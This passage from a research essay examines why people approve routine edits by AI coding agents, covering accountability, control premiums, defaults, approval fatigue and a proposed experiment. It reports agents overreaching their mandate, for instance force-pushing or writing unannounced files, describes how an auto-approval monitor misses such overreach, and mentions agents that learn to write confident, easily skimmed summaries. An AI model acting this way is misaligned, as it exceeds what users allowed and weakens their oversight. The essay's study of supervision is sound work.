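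The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because in three of the four tasks the agent only had to give an answer, so users had little to approve. The schedule task comes closest to an edit. OpenClaw wrote a schedule file to the participant's folder without announcing it, which surprised eight of the 20 participants. One complained that the agent had created an extra file and "failed to mention" it. Yet when participants rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on this task, the average was only 2.55. Most of those who minded the file would presumably have been satisfied with a line mentioning it.

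Such a notice also has a practical use, because it raises d, the chance that the user spots an error later. Several participants were similarly uneasy that the agent had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline. Reading a document leaves nothing to undo, but a user who learns of it can at least move the document elsewhere.

On all four of these tasks, participants wanted to verify the result more than they wanted the agent to ask first. For the email it was the other way round. The wish to verify did not differ significantly between tasks, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest difference. It was 3.45 even for the tuition deadline, where participants rated the agent's success at 4.80. (They may have been so sure of its success only because they had checked.)

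Rational caution explains this pattern better than a desire for the final say. An error in a schedule is as easy to fix after the agent writes the schedule as before, so a cautious user can wait and check the result. A user who wants to decide whether an action happens gains nothing from checking later, unless being able to reverse the action is enough for her.

### Answering for the result

If OpenClaw sends a professor a clumsy email on a student's behalf, the professor will think less of the student, not of OpenClaw. A developer is in a similar position when colleagues find a fault in agent-written code she submitted, and some employers require her to review that code. Personal accountability could explain why people want to see actions they expect to be fine.

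Accountability raises L, the loss if an error goes unnoticed until somebody else finds it, so it is partly a reason for ordinary caution. But it can also make a check worthwhile even if the check catches nothing. Suppose that when an error gets through, the developer has to spend an extra 20 minutes explaining it if she never read the edit, but no extra time if she read it and missed the problem. If 1% of edits are wrong, reading every edit saves her an average of 12 seconds of explaining per edit, on top of the 6 seconds it saves by catching errors. A ten-second check is then worth making, and the 12 seconds alone would justify it even if she skimmed every edit and missed every error.

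A developer like this would look much like one who wants the final say, because both would approve edits they barely read. They would differ as the agent improved. If only 0.1% of edits were wrong, the check would save the accountable developer less than 2 seconds in total, so she should stop checking, while v would stay the same for the developer who wants the final say.

In the OpenClaw study, some participants said they would check the chosen assignment file themselves before going ahead. They thought the consequences of a mistake were too serious to leave the final decision to the agent, even though they did not distrust its answer. They may have felt accountable for the outcome, or just been concerned about the grade. The study did not vary who would take the blame for a mistake, so we can't tell from the ratings how much accountability mattered.

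Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews and survey that users care whether an agent's action matched their wishes, whether it can be undone, and whether they can work out afterwards what the agent did. A person who has to explain a bad change needs a record of it, and the record is also useful to someone who only wants to repair the damage.

### Paying to keep control

Economists have tried to measure v by giving people the chance to pay for control. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) paired participants who were each about to take a quiz. Each participant looked briefly at questions from both quizzes and estimated how likely she or her partner was to answer each one correctly. She then made a series of choices between two bets, one paying $20 if she answered a certain question correctly and the other paying $20 if her partner answered a different question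 correctly.

If participants had cared only about money, their stated beliefs would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from these bets to keep control. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the 56.4% prediction already includes it. The studies of trust in agents don't compare people's choices with their own beliefs about the odds in this way.

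The size of the gap is less certain. In a working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that participants who saw their own estimates on the screen while choosing bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, against a prediction of 56.3%. Another 22 people, who never gave estimates, did so 64.9% of the time, the same share as in the published result. Owens and colleagues think that seeing the estimates discouraged people from paying for control. But since the second group's beliefs are unknown, greater confidence in themselves may explain some of their extra bets.

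In the working paper, when participants' two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with a predicted 53.8%. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they nearly always took the better odds. Control therefore mattered most when keeping it meant giving up little, and approving a two-line edit takes only a few seconds.

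Not everyone wanted control. By the stricter of two ways of counting, 18 of the 69 participants who traded money for control in a consistent way, or didn't trade at all, gave up expected earnings to bet on themselves. Six gave up earnings to bet on their partner, and the other 45 did neither.

When Owens and colleagues estimated how much each person would pay for control, they found no sign that having more information about the partner's ability lowered the amount. In the group with the most information, participants bet on themselves 59.7% of the time, almost exactly the 59.3% that their beliefs predicted. But that average includes a few people who repeatedly paid to bet on their partner.

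Other experiments support the basic finding. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz separated the value of having the right to decide from the value of the better outcomes it may bring, and found that a large majority of participants valued the right for its own sake. In a working paper, Freundt and Herz also found an intrinsic preference for choosing in a large online sample, again with substantial differences between people.

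People therefore do want the final say, at least in experiments with money. Whether that desire is strong enough to explain why they approve routine edits depends on how it scales with the stakes. If the developer would give up 8% to 15% of what a correct label is worth to her, and the label is worth a minute of her time, then v is between 5 and 9 seconds, slightly less than a ten-second check takes. If the label is worth five minutes, v is between 24 and 45 seconds, and she should approve every such edit. No experiment shows that the percentages carry over in this way. Participants also made only about ten choices each, and people may not still enjoy deciding by the five-hundredth choice.

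Betting on oneself is also quite different from supervising an agent. Participants who kept control had to answer the question themselves, whereas a developer lets the agent do the work and decides only whether to accept it.

### Algorithms that people can adjust

Experiments on algorithm aversion come closer to that arrangement. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardized maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use either their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

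When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% did. Participants with either option also predicted more accurately, because more of them relied on the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed before they would choose the model. With no adjustment allowed, 47% chose it. The share was 71% when they could adjust predictions by up to either ten or five percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust by up to two. The model's average error was 17.5 percentiles. Even moving every prediction two percentiles in the right direction would only reduce that to 15.5, which would earn the same bonus under the payment rule. Participants with the two-percentile limit moved predictions by an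 average of only 1.33 percentiles.

Dietvorst and colleagues take this to mean that people want some control over the outcome, but not more control. They also suggest that people dislike accepting errors they know are coming, and want to be able to step in when a prediction looks wrong. That would be caution, though poorly calculated when people can change the prediction so little. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers a third interpretation, that people will use an algorithm's prediction as long as they have had some small influence on it. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred another participant's predictions when they could modify them, so the effect is not limited to machines.

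If a little control is enough, an agent that edits the label immediately and lets the developer change or undo the edit might satisfy her just as well as one that asks for approval first. This would fit the OpenClaw participants' weaker demand for approval on tasks where they could still accept or reject the result.

But the participants in these experiments knew that the model was often badly wrong, so the experiments don't show what people want from an agent that does well. The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues makes distrust even harder to separate from the wish for control. People who had been able to modify the model's predictions were more likely to believe that it was better than they were and to choose a model again. Control apparently raised their opinion of the model. A developer who has the final say over her agent's edits might therefore come to expect fewer errors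 from it, and her distrust and her wish for control would appear to fade together.

### Control over AI partners

Studies with AI systems have found a similar preference for control, but have not separated it from the other motives as well as the betting experiment did. Wheeler and colleagues also asked their survey respondents to describe in their own words how they wanted AI to be involved. Many were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as a person stayed involved, oversaw the work or had final authority. Those answers don't show whether people wanted authority for its own sake or to prevent mistakes. (Respondents who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling also wanted less of it, but they may have wanted to do the activity themselves, which an approval prompt doesn't offer.)

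In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooking game with an AI partner and earned a bonus for each dish delivered. They tried three versions of the partner: one whose behavior they could change through its settings, one with fixed settings and one with hidden settings. A statistical model that accounted for players' scores with each version predicted that they would choose the controllable partner most of the time in every layout of the game. Higher scores therefore don't seem to explain the whole preference. But players also judged the partner more effective when they could control it, so they may have chosen it because they expected to do better.

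*Choose Your Agent* (2026) examines a negotiation game in which people could have an AI advisor, which left the decisions to them, or an AI delegate, which decided for them. People preferred the advisor, even though it meant more mental work. Those who did often said they wanted to stay in control, which the paper interprets as a control premium. But it acknowledges that some people may instead have doubted that the AI would negotiate well, since the instructions deliberately didn't reveal how good it was.

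## How much supervision comes from default settings and habit?

Participants in the betting experiment chose to keep control, but a developer can end up approving her agent's edits just because the agent came with approval prompts switched on and she started work without changing the setting.

A developer who keeps an agent's default approval prompts may also get into the habit of pressing "allow" without reading after several hundred of them. Default settings and habit can also occur separately. A developer who has never opened the settings might still read every edit closely. Another might choose to have prompts when she installs the agent, then stop reading them within a month.

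### Defaults and company rules

When Anthropic collected the usage figures it published in February 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, and in that mode a second model reviews actions. But according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, some terminal sessions still start in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks the user, and display a notice that auto mode isn't the default for the user's organization.

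Codex asks for approval less often. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its defaults let it write only inside the active workspace and give it no network access. Within those limits, its Auto preset lets it edit files and run commands without asking.

| Setting | What the agent does without asking | When it asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Reads and searches | Before commands and file changes |
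| Claude Code, auto mode | Edits inside the project, and other actions that the second model allows | After the second model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total |
| Codex, Auto preset | Reads, edits and commands inside the working folder | Before going beyond the sandbox |

Of these three settings, only Manual mode would show the developer an approval prompt for the misspelled label. She, her employer or Anthropic might have chosen that mode, and a record of her approval would not show which of them did.

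Other products build in confirmations. OpenAI's Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences and required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, according to a review by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) of how companies manage the risks of agents. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers decide which tool calls wait for a person to approve, edit or reject them.

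Employers can also require supervision. When Anthropic launched auto mode, administrators could disable it for their companies, and it was off by default in the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A developer at a company that had disabled it might have approved edits all day only because her employer required it. Company rules can also reduce approvals. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows settings that confine Codex to a sandbox and send approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of the user. The reviewing agent can approve low-risk actions without interrupting anyone.

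Neither company appears to have published how many users change these defaults. The closest evidence is that experienced users ran over 40% of Claude Code sessions on full auto-approve when manual approval was the default. Anthropic says many users in manual mode also loosened the default by setting up blanket rules for convenience, some of which let the agent run any shell command. A session in manual mode may therefore involve few prompts, and the user may have decided which ones remain.

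Changing the mode takes little effort, at least in the terminal, where users can press Shift+Tab, according to the notice. Most of the five minutes in the earlier example would be spent working out what the new setting permits. But before auto mode existed, the alternatives weren't attractive. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, and the option that removed all prompts is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. A developer who considered both and kept the prompts was making a choice, even though her settings were the same as those of someone who had never considered the alternatives.

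Anthropic's change of default from Manual mode to auto mode could show how much supervision was due to inertia. If people had kept the prompts on only because they were the default, few would switch back. But cautious users might also stay in auto mode, because a second model checks riskier actions in their place. So a low rate of switching back would not be enough to show inertia, and no figures on it seem to be public.

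### What a 93% approval rate means

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company connects this with approval fatigue, in which people approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. But careful users would also approve nearly every prompt from a reliable agent.

The approval rate isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how often users catch it. If users reject only wrong actions and catch all of them, then 7% of the actions they see are wrong. If they catch 60%, as in the developer's example, about 12% are wrong. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, about half are wrong, which is hard to believe but consistent with the approval rate. Users also reject some correct actions, for instance because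 they have changed their minds, so fewer than 7% might be wrong.

The rejections show that some people respond to the content of the prompts, but they could all come from a minority. If a fifth of the prompts went to careful users who rejected 35% of them, everyone else could approve every prompt without reading it and the overall approval rate would still be 93%.

The figure also combines file edits with commands. Users may accept 99% of one-line edits and a much lower share of deletions. When a user sets a rule to always allow a command she trusts, that command stops producing prompts, so the remaining prompts are more likely to give her a reason to refuse.

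Approval prompts can be worth the time even when the approval rate is high. In the developer's example, 100 ten-second checks take just under 17 minutes and an error that slips through wastes 16.5 minutes on average, so she would roughly break even if she correctly rejected one edit in a hundred. A developer who approves 98% of edits could therefore be using her time well if the other 2% are real errors.

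### Letting a model approve actions

Auto mode, Anthropic's main answer to approval fatigue, uses a model to review the agent's actions in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This keeps the agent from persuading the model to make a bad decision, and keeps malicious instructions on a web page from reaching the model.

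In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from the company's employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overreach, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, about 21 times as many as the full system.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it rests on so few cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. They weren't random, though, because Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewing model might find harder or easier to catch.

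In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the model took this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite shared history. The user would have known at once whether she meant that. Anthropic has tried rewording the model's instructions but hasn't found a version that helps more than it hurts.

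Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action. The 93% figure doesn't show how many users are in the careful group. Judging by the testers' 13.6%, the group could be small, but planted commands differ too much from real overreach to compare that figure directly with auto mode's results.

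### People who choose to be asked

Researchers can remove the influence of defaults by making people decide when an agent should ask. Yan did this with some of the 113 participants in an August 2026 study, none of whom worked in the software industry. All of them supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach. The assistant asked 34 participants about every action. For another 44, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

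They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. They had therefore asked for every prompt they later saw, which counts against the idea that people supervise only because a product makes them. But they may have chosen "ask" more because of the options available than because they liked prompts. Each category covered very different actions, so a rule that allowed the airport ride the user wanted would also have allowed a $25 lounge pass. Yan also points out that "ask" can look like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never".

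It was less cautious than it looked. When their rules sent overreach to them for a decision, these participants approved it in 133 of 199 cases (66.8%), while participants whom the assistant asked about every action approved it in 96 of 238 (40.3%). The approval rates were 61% and 32% for the lounge pass, and 74% and 35% for reading the user's private messages.

This comparison was exploratory and imperfect. Anyone who chose "never" or "allow" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the people who still got prompts about private messages may have been more relaxed about privacy. However, this can't explain the whole gap. The rules settled 46 instances of overreach without a prompt, and even if participants would have refused all of them, their approval rate would have been 54%, still well above 40%.

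Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference. The people who approved the least overreach answered all 18 prompts, while those with standing rules answered 10.9 on average. The rule-setters didn't rush either, taking about nine seconds per prompt compared with about eight in the other group. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan's design can't show this. The study took about 11 minutes, so it also can't show how months of prompts affect attention.

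Approving overreach isn't always careless. The assistant called the airport to confirm a flight without being told to, and all 31 rule-setters who saw a prompt about it approved, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Other approvals are harder to defend as considered. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a rule-setter who had said "never" to an instance of overreach later got a prompt about it, and in 24 of those they approved it. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, but wanting to be asked evidently didn't ensure that they would refuse what they had said they didn't want.

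The four rules covered spending, communication, deletion and private data, which people have more reason to guard than a label under version control. Actions outside these categories ran without a prompt, and participants had no way to request one. Yan's results therefore don't show whether people would choose to approve routine edits. The study was also a simulation, so nobody lost money or privacy when a participant approved the wrong action.

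### Careful people who miss errors

A person who reads every edit can still fail to notice that one is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In another two, its code failed the automated checks, which displayed a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

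They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those their extra checks were too general to help much, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In 40 tasks they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of the 35, they didn't understand what the evidence meant. To catch the billing error with a test, for instance, a participant had to think of entering a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

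Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

These results concern q, the chance in the formula that a check catches an error. If the developer catches 39% of wrong edits instead of 60%, a check in the original example is worth about 20 seconds instead of 30. If she believes that she catches 90%, she will value it at about 45 seconds, and would willingly spend half a minute on a check that saves her only 20 seconds. She may do this even with an accurate view of the agent's error rate, because she is overestimating her own ability to spot errors rather than distrusting the agent.

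People may check an agent's work out of rational caution even if the checks catch little. Errors that get past a developer aren't proof that she was approving edits out of habit, because she may have read each one and believed she understood it. A sincere wish to prevent mistakes is also poor evidence that supervision prevents them.

The 39% figure doesn't apply to a misspelled label, which is much easier to check than a new function. Even among these tasks, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Participants were also reviewing finished code in a laboratory, and one admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

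Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that good results can make people less careful. Participants fixed a silent defect 12 times out of 24 when it came right after a task with a visible failure, but once out of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. If it is real, it matters for everyday approvals, because a developer whose agent gets 99% of its edits right will nearly always have just seen a correct edit.

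### Should people have to approve every action?

If approval prompts often fail to produce careful checks, requiring one for every action may add little safety. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that repeated prompts create friction when a task involves dozens of actions, and that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its alternative is Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts, and the user can still interrupt later. According to Anthropic, the overall strategy is usually what people most want to judge. A legal requirement to approve each step would take up users' time without directing their attention to the decisions they care about.

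Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, but the concern extends beyond companies that sell them. Bengio and colleagues, whose review had contributors from universities, government institutes and companies, think it is impossible for people to approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

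Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that constant approvals wear people down, but they worry more about how supervising agents for long periods erodes the attention and skill that good supervision needs. A developer who rarely writes code gets worse at judging it, and so is least prepared to step in when the agent fails. In their view, approving plans doesn't solve this. They cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which some developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would actually do.

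They also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then have even less reason to look closely.

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues would save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment, rather than have them approve everything, and would group related edits so that a user can review them together. They differ from Anthropic on how much effort users should have to put into those decisions. They suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, and that known errors be planted to test whether users are still paying attention. They also want employers to schedule breaks and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder,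 and that monitoring how well employees check an agent is a form of workplace surveillance.

Their evidence that supervision erodes skill comes largely from older kinds of automation, chatbot studies, and users' own accounts. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give that claim only mixed support. Participants with more experience using agents were no worse at fixing silent defects, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a gradual decline. Participants also improved from 27.8% in the first three tasks to 51.4% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions did. This improvement fits the suggestion that people check better when they find out what they missed, though practice may explain some of it.

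Yan provides the best argument for asking about every action. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% when a model handled some of the decisions and about 40% with standing rules. Yan tested standing rules against each of the other two designs, and the difference from asking every time remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap of about six points between asking every time and using the model could be due to chance. Asking every time can therefore give some protection, at least during a short study. But participants still let about 40% of the overreach through, even though they had not spent months approving prompts.

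For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent acts unless the user cancels. The user can also undo the action later. Singapore's government framework for agents, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, asks organizations to consider human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and boundaries that users set themselves. Correcting a label under version control would normally fall into none of the first three categories, so under such a scheme the developer would see a prompt only if she had asked for one.

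## What study would separate the explanations?

To find out why a developer checks a two-line edit, researchers would have to change one possible reason at a time and see whether she still checks. None of the studies described so far does that for routine, reversible actions.

People's survey answers may not match their behavior. Mittal and colleagues, for example, had only participants' own accounts of how they responded, or would respond, to a failure. People can also give similar ratings when their behavior differs greatly. In Yan's study, participants reported feeling highly in control under all three permission designs, although those with standing rules blocked much less overreach.

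Usage logs have the opposite problem, because they record approvals but not the beliefs behind them.

Small experiments often change several things at once. Pochampally and colleagues chose five tasks to vary in privacy, stakes and reversibility. But they rated two tasks, sending the email and checking the assignment, as irreversible and more sensitive, and the other three as reversible and low in privacy risk. No analysis of those ratings can separate the effects of privacy and reversibility. Yan compared whole permission designs that differ in several ways, and recruited some later participants only for the standing-rules group, so those participants weren't randomly assigned.

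### Four changes to one agent

Each participant would spend half an hour managing the website of a small fictional club. She would first choose some conventions, such as whether the site uses "register" or "sign up" and which folder holds meeting minutes. An agent would then make 20 label edits and file moves in a versioned folder that nobody else can see. Each mistake left at the end would take $2 off her bonus, and she could leave as soon as the work was done.

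An edit counts as a mistake if it breaks an instruction or one of her conventions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment with 296 people, similarly scored AI agents on whether they predicted the choices participants had made themselves.

A computer then makes four random assignments for each participant:

| What varies | Half of the participants | The other half |
|---|---|---|
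| Track record | See no record | See how often the agent got such edits wrong in tests |
| Context | Get an agent that has only the instructions | Get an agent that also has their conventions, and know this |
| Undo | Can restore old versions themselves | Also get an alert for every mistake and a button that reverses it |
| Default | Start with approval prompts on | Start with approval prompts off |

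The assignments are independent, so this factorial design has 16 combinations and lets researchers estimate the effect of each change separately. The main outcome is whether the participant checks an edit, before or after it happens. If she stops checking only when the agent has her conventions, for example, the earlier predictions suggest that she was checking because the agent lacked context.

The study has to give the context to the agent rather than to the person supervising it. *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024) found that people and AI performed better together when the people had more information about the task, but that doesn't show whether people supervise less when the AI has more information.

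Participants should be able to change the default with one click, and should know that a computer picked it at random. Otherwise some would leave the prompts on because they took the setting as advice from whoever built the agent, and their belief about risk would look like inertia.

### Experiments on undo

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing undo with real users. Its system, TaskVM, supervises an agent that works through ordinary applications on a screen. If a user postpones a meeting, TaskVM lists what should change, what must stay as it is (such as a flight booking) and what the applications currently show. It also saves checkpoints the user can roll back to and marks irreversible actions.

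Each of the 37 participants used both TaskVM and a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded agent behavior, so the agent was equally competent in each. Participants rated their trust at 5.54 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat, and their control over recovery at 5.56 and 4.63. Eleven participants made a total of 17 rollbacks with TaskVM, while two made a total of four with chat.

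This shows that people use an undo function when they have one. It doesn't show that they supervise less, because every task included a disruption that required the user to step in. TaskVM also combined rollback with several other features, including a separate model that verified the agent's work, and any of these could have raised trust. Still, trust rose even though the agent behaved identically, which suggests that an undo button may change how many errors people expect. Researchers who vary whether undo is available should therefore ask participants again afterwards how many errors they expect.

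In automated tests, TaskVM's undo restored the protected earlier state in four of the six trials where this applied. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) argues that an operation can be undone only if it preserved whatever is needed to reverse it, so designers can't simply add undo to an interface later.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the user must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The paper's tests show how an apparently successful undo can still do damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased what a colleague had added since. Deleting a database table the agent had created made the database look untouched, but also destroyed a row somebody had added later. In Git, the documented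 way to reverse a commit did not bring back the record of an unfinished merge.

People also disagree about which actions meet these requirements. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list of 536 tools labeled 31 as allowing exact restoration. When one of the pair reviewed a sample that included all 31, with an AI system proposing most of the ratings, only two tools in the sample received that label. An experimenter should therefore test the undo for each action rather than rely on a label. This is fairly easy on the club website, since one person works on it, nobody outside sees it, and the researchers know every convention that an alert has to cover.

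### The error rate that people expect

Before showing participants a track record, researchers should ask them how many of 100 such edits the agent would get wrong, and pay a bonus for guesses close to the measured number. *Should I State or Should I Show?* used paid guesses like these to measure how accurate participants thought the AI agents were.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants were more likely to hand a decision to the AI when they believed more strongly that it would be right. The link was strongest for grammar tasks and weakest for questions about images, where people already delegated a lot. But people who expect an AI to do well may also differ in other ways. Showing the record to a random half of participants would test whether changing the belief changes the behavior.

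The agent's error rate has to be measured precisely enough to tell whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose a check takes ten seconds, the participant values her time at $12 an hour, and she would catch 60% of mistakes at a prompt but notice none later. The check costs her about 3 cents and is worthwhile if more than about 2.8% of edits are wrong. If the agent made one mistake in 100 test edits, its true error rate could plausibly be above 5%. Ten mistakes in 1,000 edits would narrow the range to between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Researchers can run these tests before recruiting participants.

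If a participant's estimate is above 2.8% and the measured rate is below that, distrust can explain her checking. Researchers should also ask how many mistakes she expects to catch and compare that with how many she catches, to rule out overconfidence in her checking.

### The price of being asked first

Researchers can measure how much somebody values approval prompts by making her pay for them. If they charged whatever price she named, she would have a reason to name a low one. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, described in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), removes this incentive.

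When this method is applied to approval prompts, the participant states the highest price she would pay for the agent to ask before an edit. A computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she pays the drawn price and the agent asks. If it is higher, she pays nothing and the agent makes the edit without asking.

Suppose a prompt is worth 8 cents to her. If she says 15 cents and the computer draws 12, she pays 12 cents for something worth 8. If she says 3 cents and the computer draws 5, she misses the chance to buy it for 5. Saying 8 avoids both mistakes. The computer's draw sets the price and her answer decides only whether she buys, so she can't get a better deal by lying.

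Her price will include any value she places on catching mistakes. If she thinks 5% of edits are wrong, then under the assumptions above a prompt saves her 6 cents on average and costs about 3 cents of her time, so she has reason to pay up to about 3 cents out of caution. If she offers 8 cents, the other 5 are v, the value she places on having the final say, unless she has misjudged something else.

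The study could measure v more cleanly when there are almost no errors to catch. For the last few edits, the participant could type the new label herself, and the screen could confirm that the agent's version matches it letter for letter. Prompts would be off unless she bought them. Even if she thought one edit in 1,000 was still wrong, a prompt would save her only about a tenth of a cent on average. Anyone who still paid to be asked would probably want the final say.

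The user might also just be curious about what the agent is doing. Researchers could measure how much she would pay for a message that shows her the agent's edit but doesn't let her stop it, and how much for a prompt that also lets her stop it. The difference is what she would pay for the authority to decide.

The computer should sometimes draw negative prices, which pay her to accept a prompt. If she cares only about money, she would want about 3 cents for each pointless prompt. Accepting one for free would mean that she values the final say at about 3 cents.

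In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) first found two lotteries that each participant considered equally good. They then offered each participant ten choices between picking a lottery personally, at varying prices, and letting another participant pick. The 1,422 participants would pay an average of 5.0% of the lottery's value to choose. But 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% were indifferent, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. A study that allowed only positive prices would have missed the last group and overestimated the average.

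The average price in that experiment fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person. The value of the final say may therefore depend on who or what would otherwise decide, so a study of AI agents has to use an AI agent. The experiment gave participants a series of choices between paying and delegating. This is easier to understand than naming a maximum price, and would be a sensible alternative if participants found the random draw confusing. *Measuring preferences for algorithms* (2024) proposes a similar menu, which varies how much people earn for giving up control to an algorithm.

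Some evidence already suggests that a good track record isn't enough to make people delegate. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both AI and human agents, even when they were told that the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which is evidence against a special distrust of machines. The paper suggests that people generally prefer to make decisions themselves. That is plausible, but people who are told that an agent is better don't necessarily believe it would outperform them, so researchers should show participants the agent's record and then ask how well they expect it to perform compared with themselves.

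The price of a prompt for label edits might not apply to anything else. In three experiments with 841 people in total, Schaap varied how much control people kept and how much they stood to gain. Both mattered, but people weighed them differently in financial and romantic settings.

### How many participants it takes

Suppose 60% of participants check a given edit without one of the four changes and 50% check it with the change. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With one decision per person, the number needed in each group is

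n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Comparing two groups takes 770 people in total. Testing the four changes in four separate experiments would take 3,080, but in the factorial design each person counts towards all four comparisons, so 770 could be enough.

The changes probably affect one another. With guaranteed undo and alerts, for instance, a better track record gives participants little further reason to check less. If the record lowers checking by ten points without the undo feature and not at all with it, the average effect is only five points. Researchers should then test for the effect of the record among people without the undo feature. That takes 770 people in that half of the study and 1,540 in total, or about 97 in each of the 16 combinations.

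A single combination would still give only a rough estimate. If 20 of 97 people kept checking after all four changes, the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 30%.

Each participant makes 20 decisions, which helps less than it might seem. Somebody who checks the first edit will probably check the second as well. If ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, and each person makes m decisions, the required number of people per group is

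385 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / m

If each person makes 20 decisions and the correlation between those decisions is 0.5, the study needs 203 people per group instead of 385. If the correlation is 0.9, it needs 349. Habit makes each person's decisions more alike, so the reduction could be small. Even with unlimited decisions per person, the study would need 193 people per group at a correlation of 0.5.

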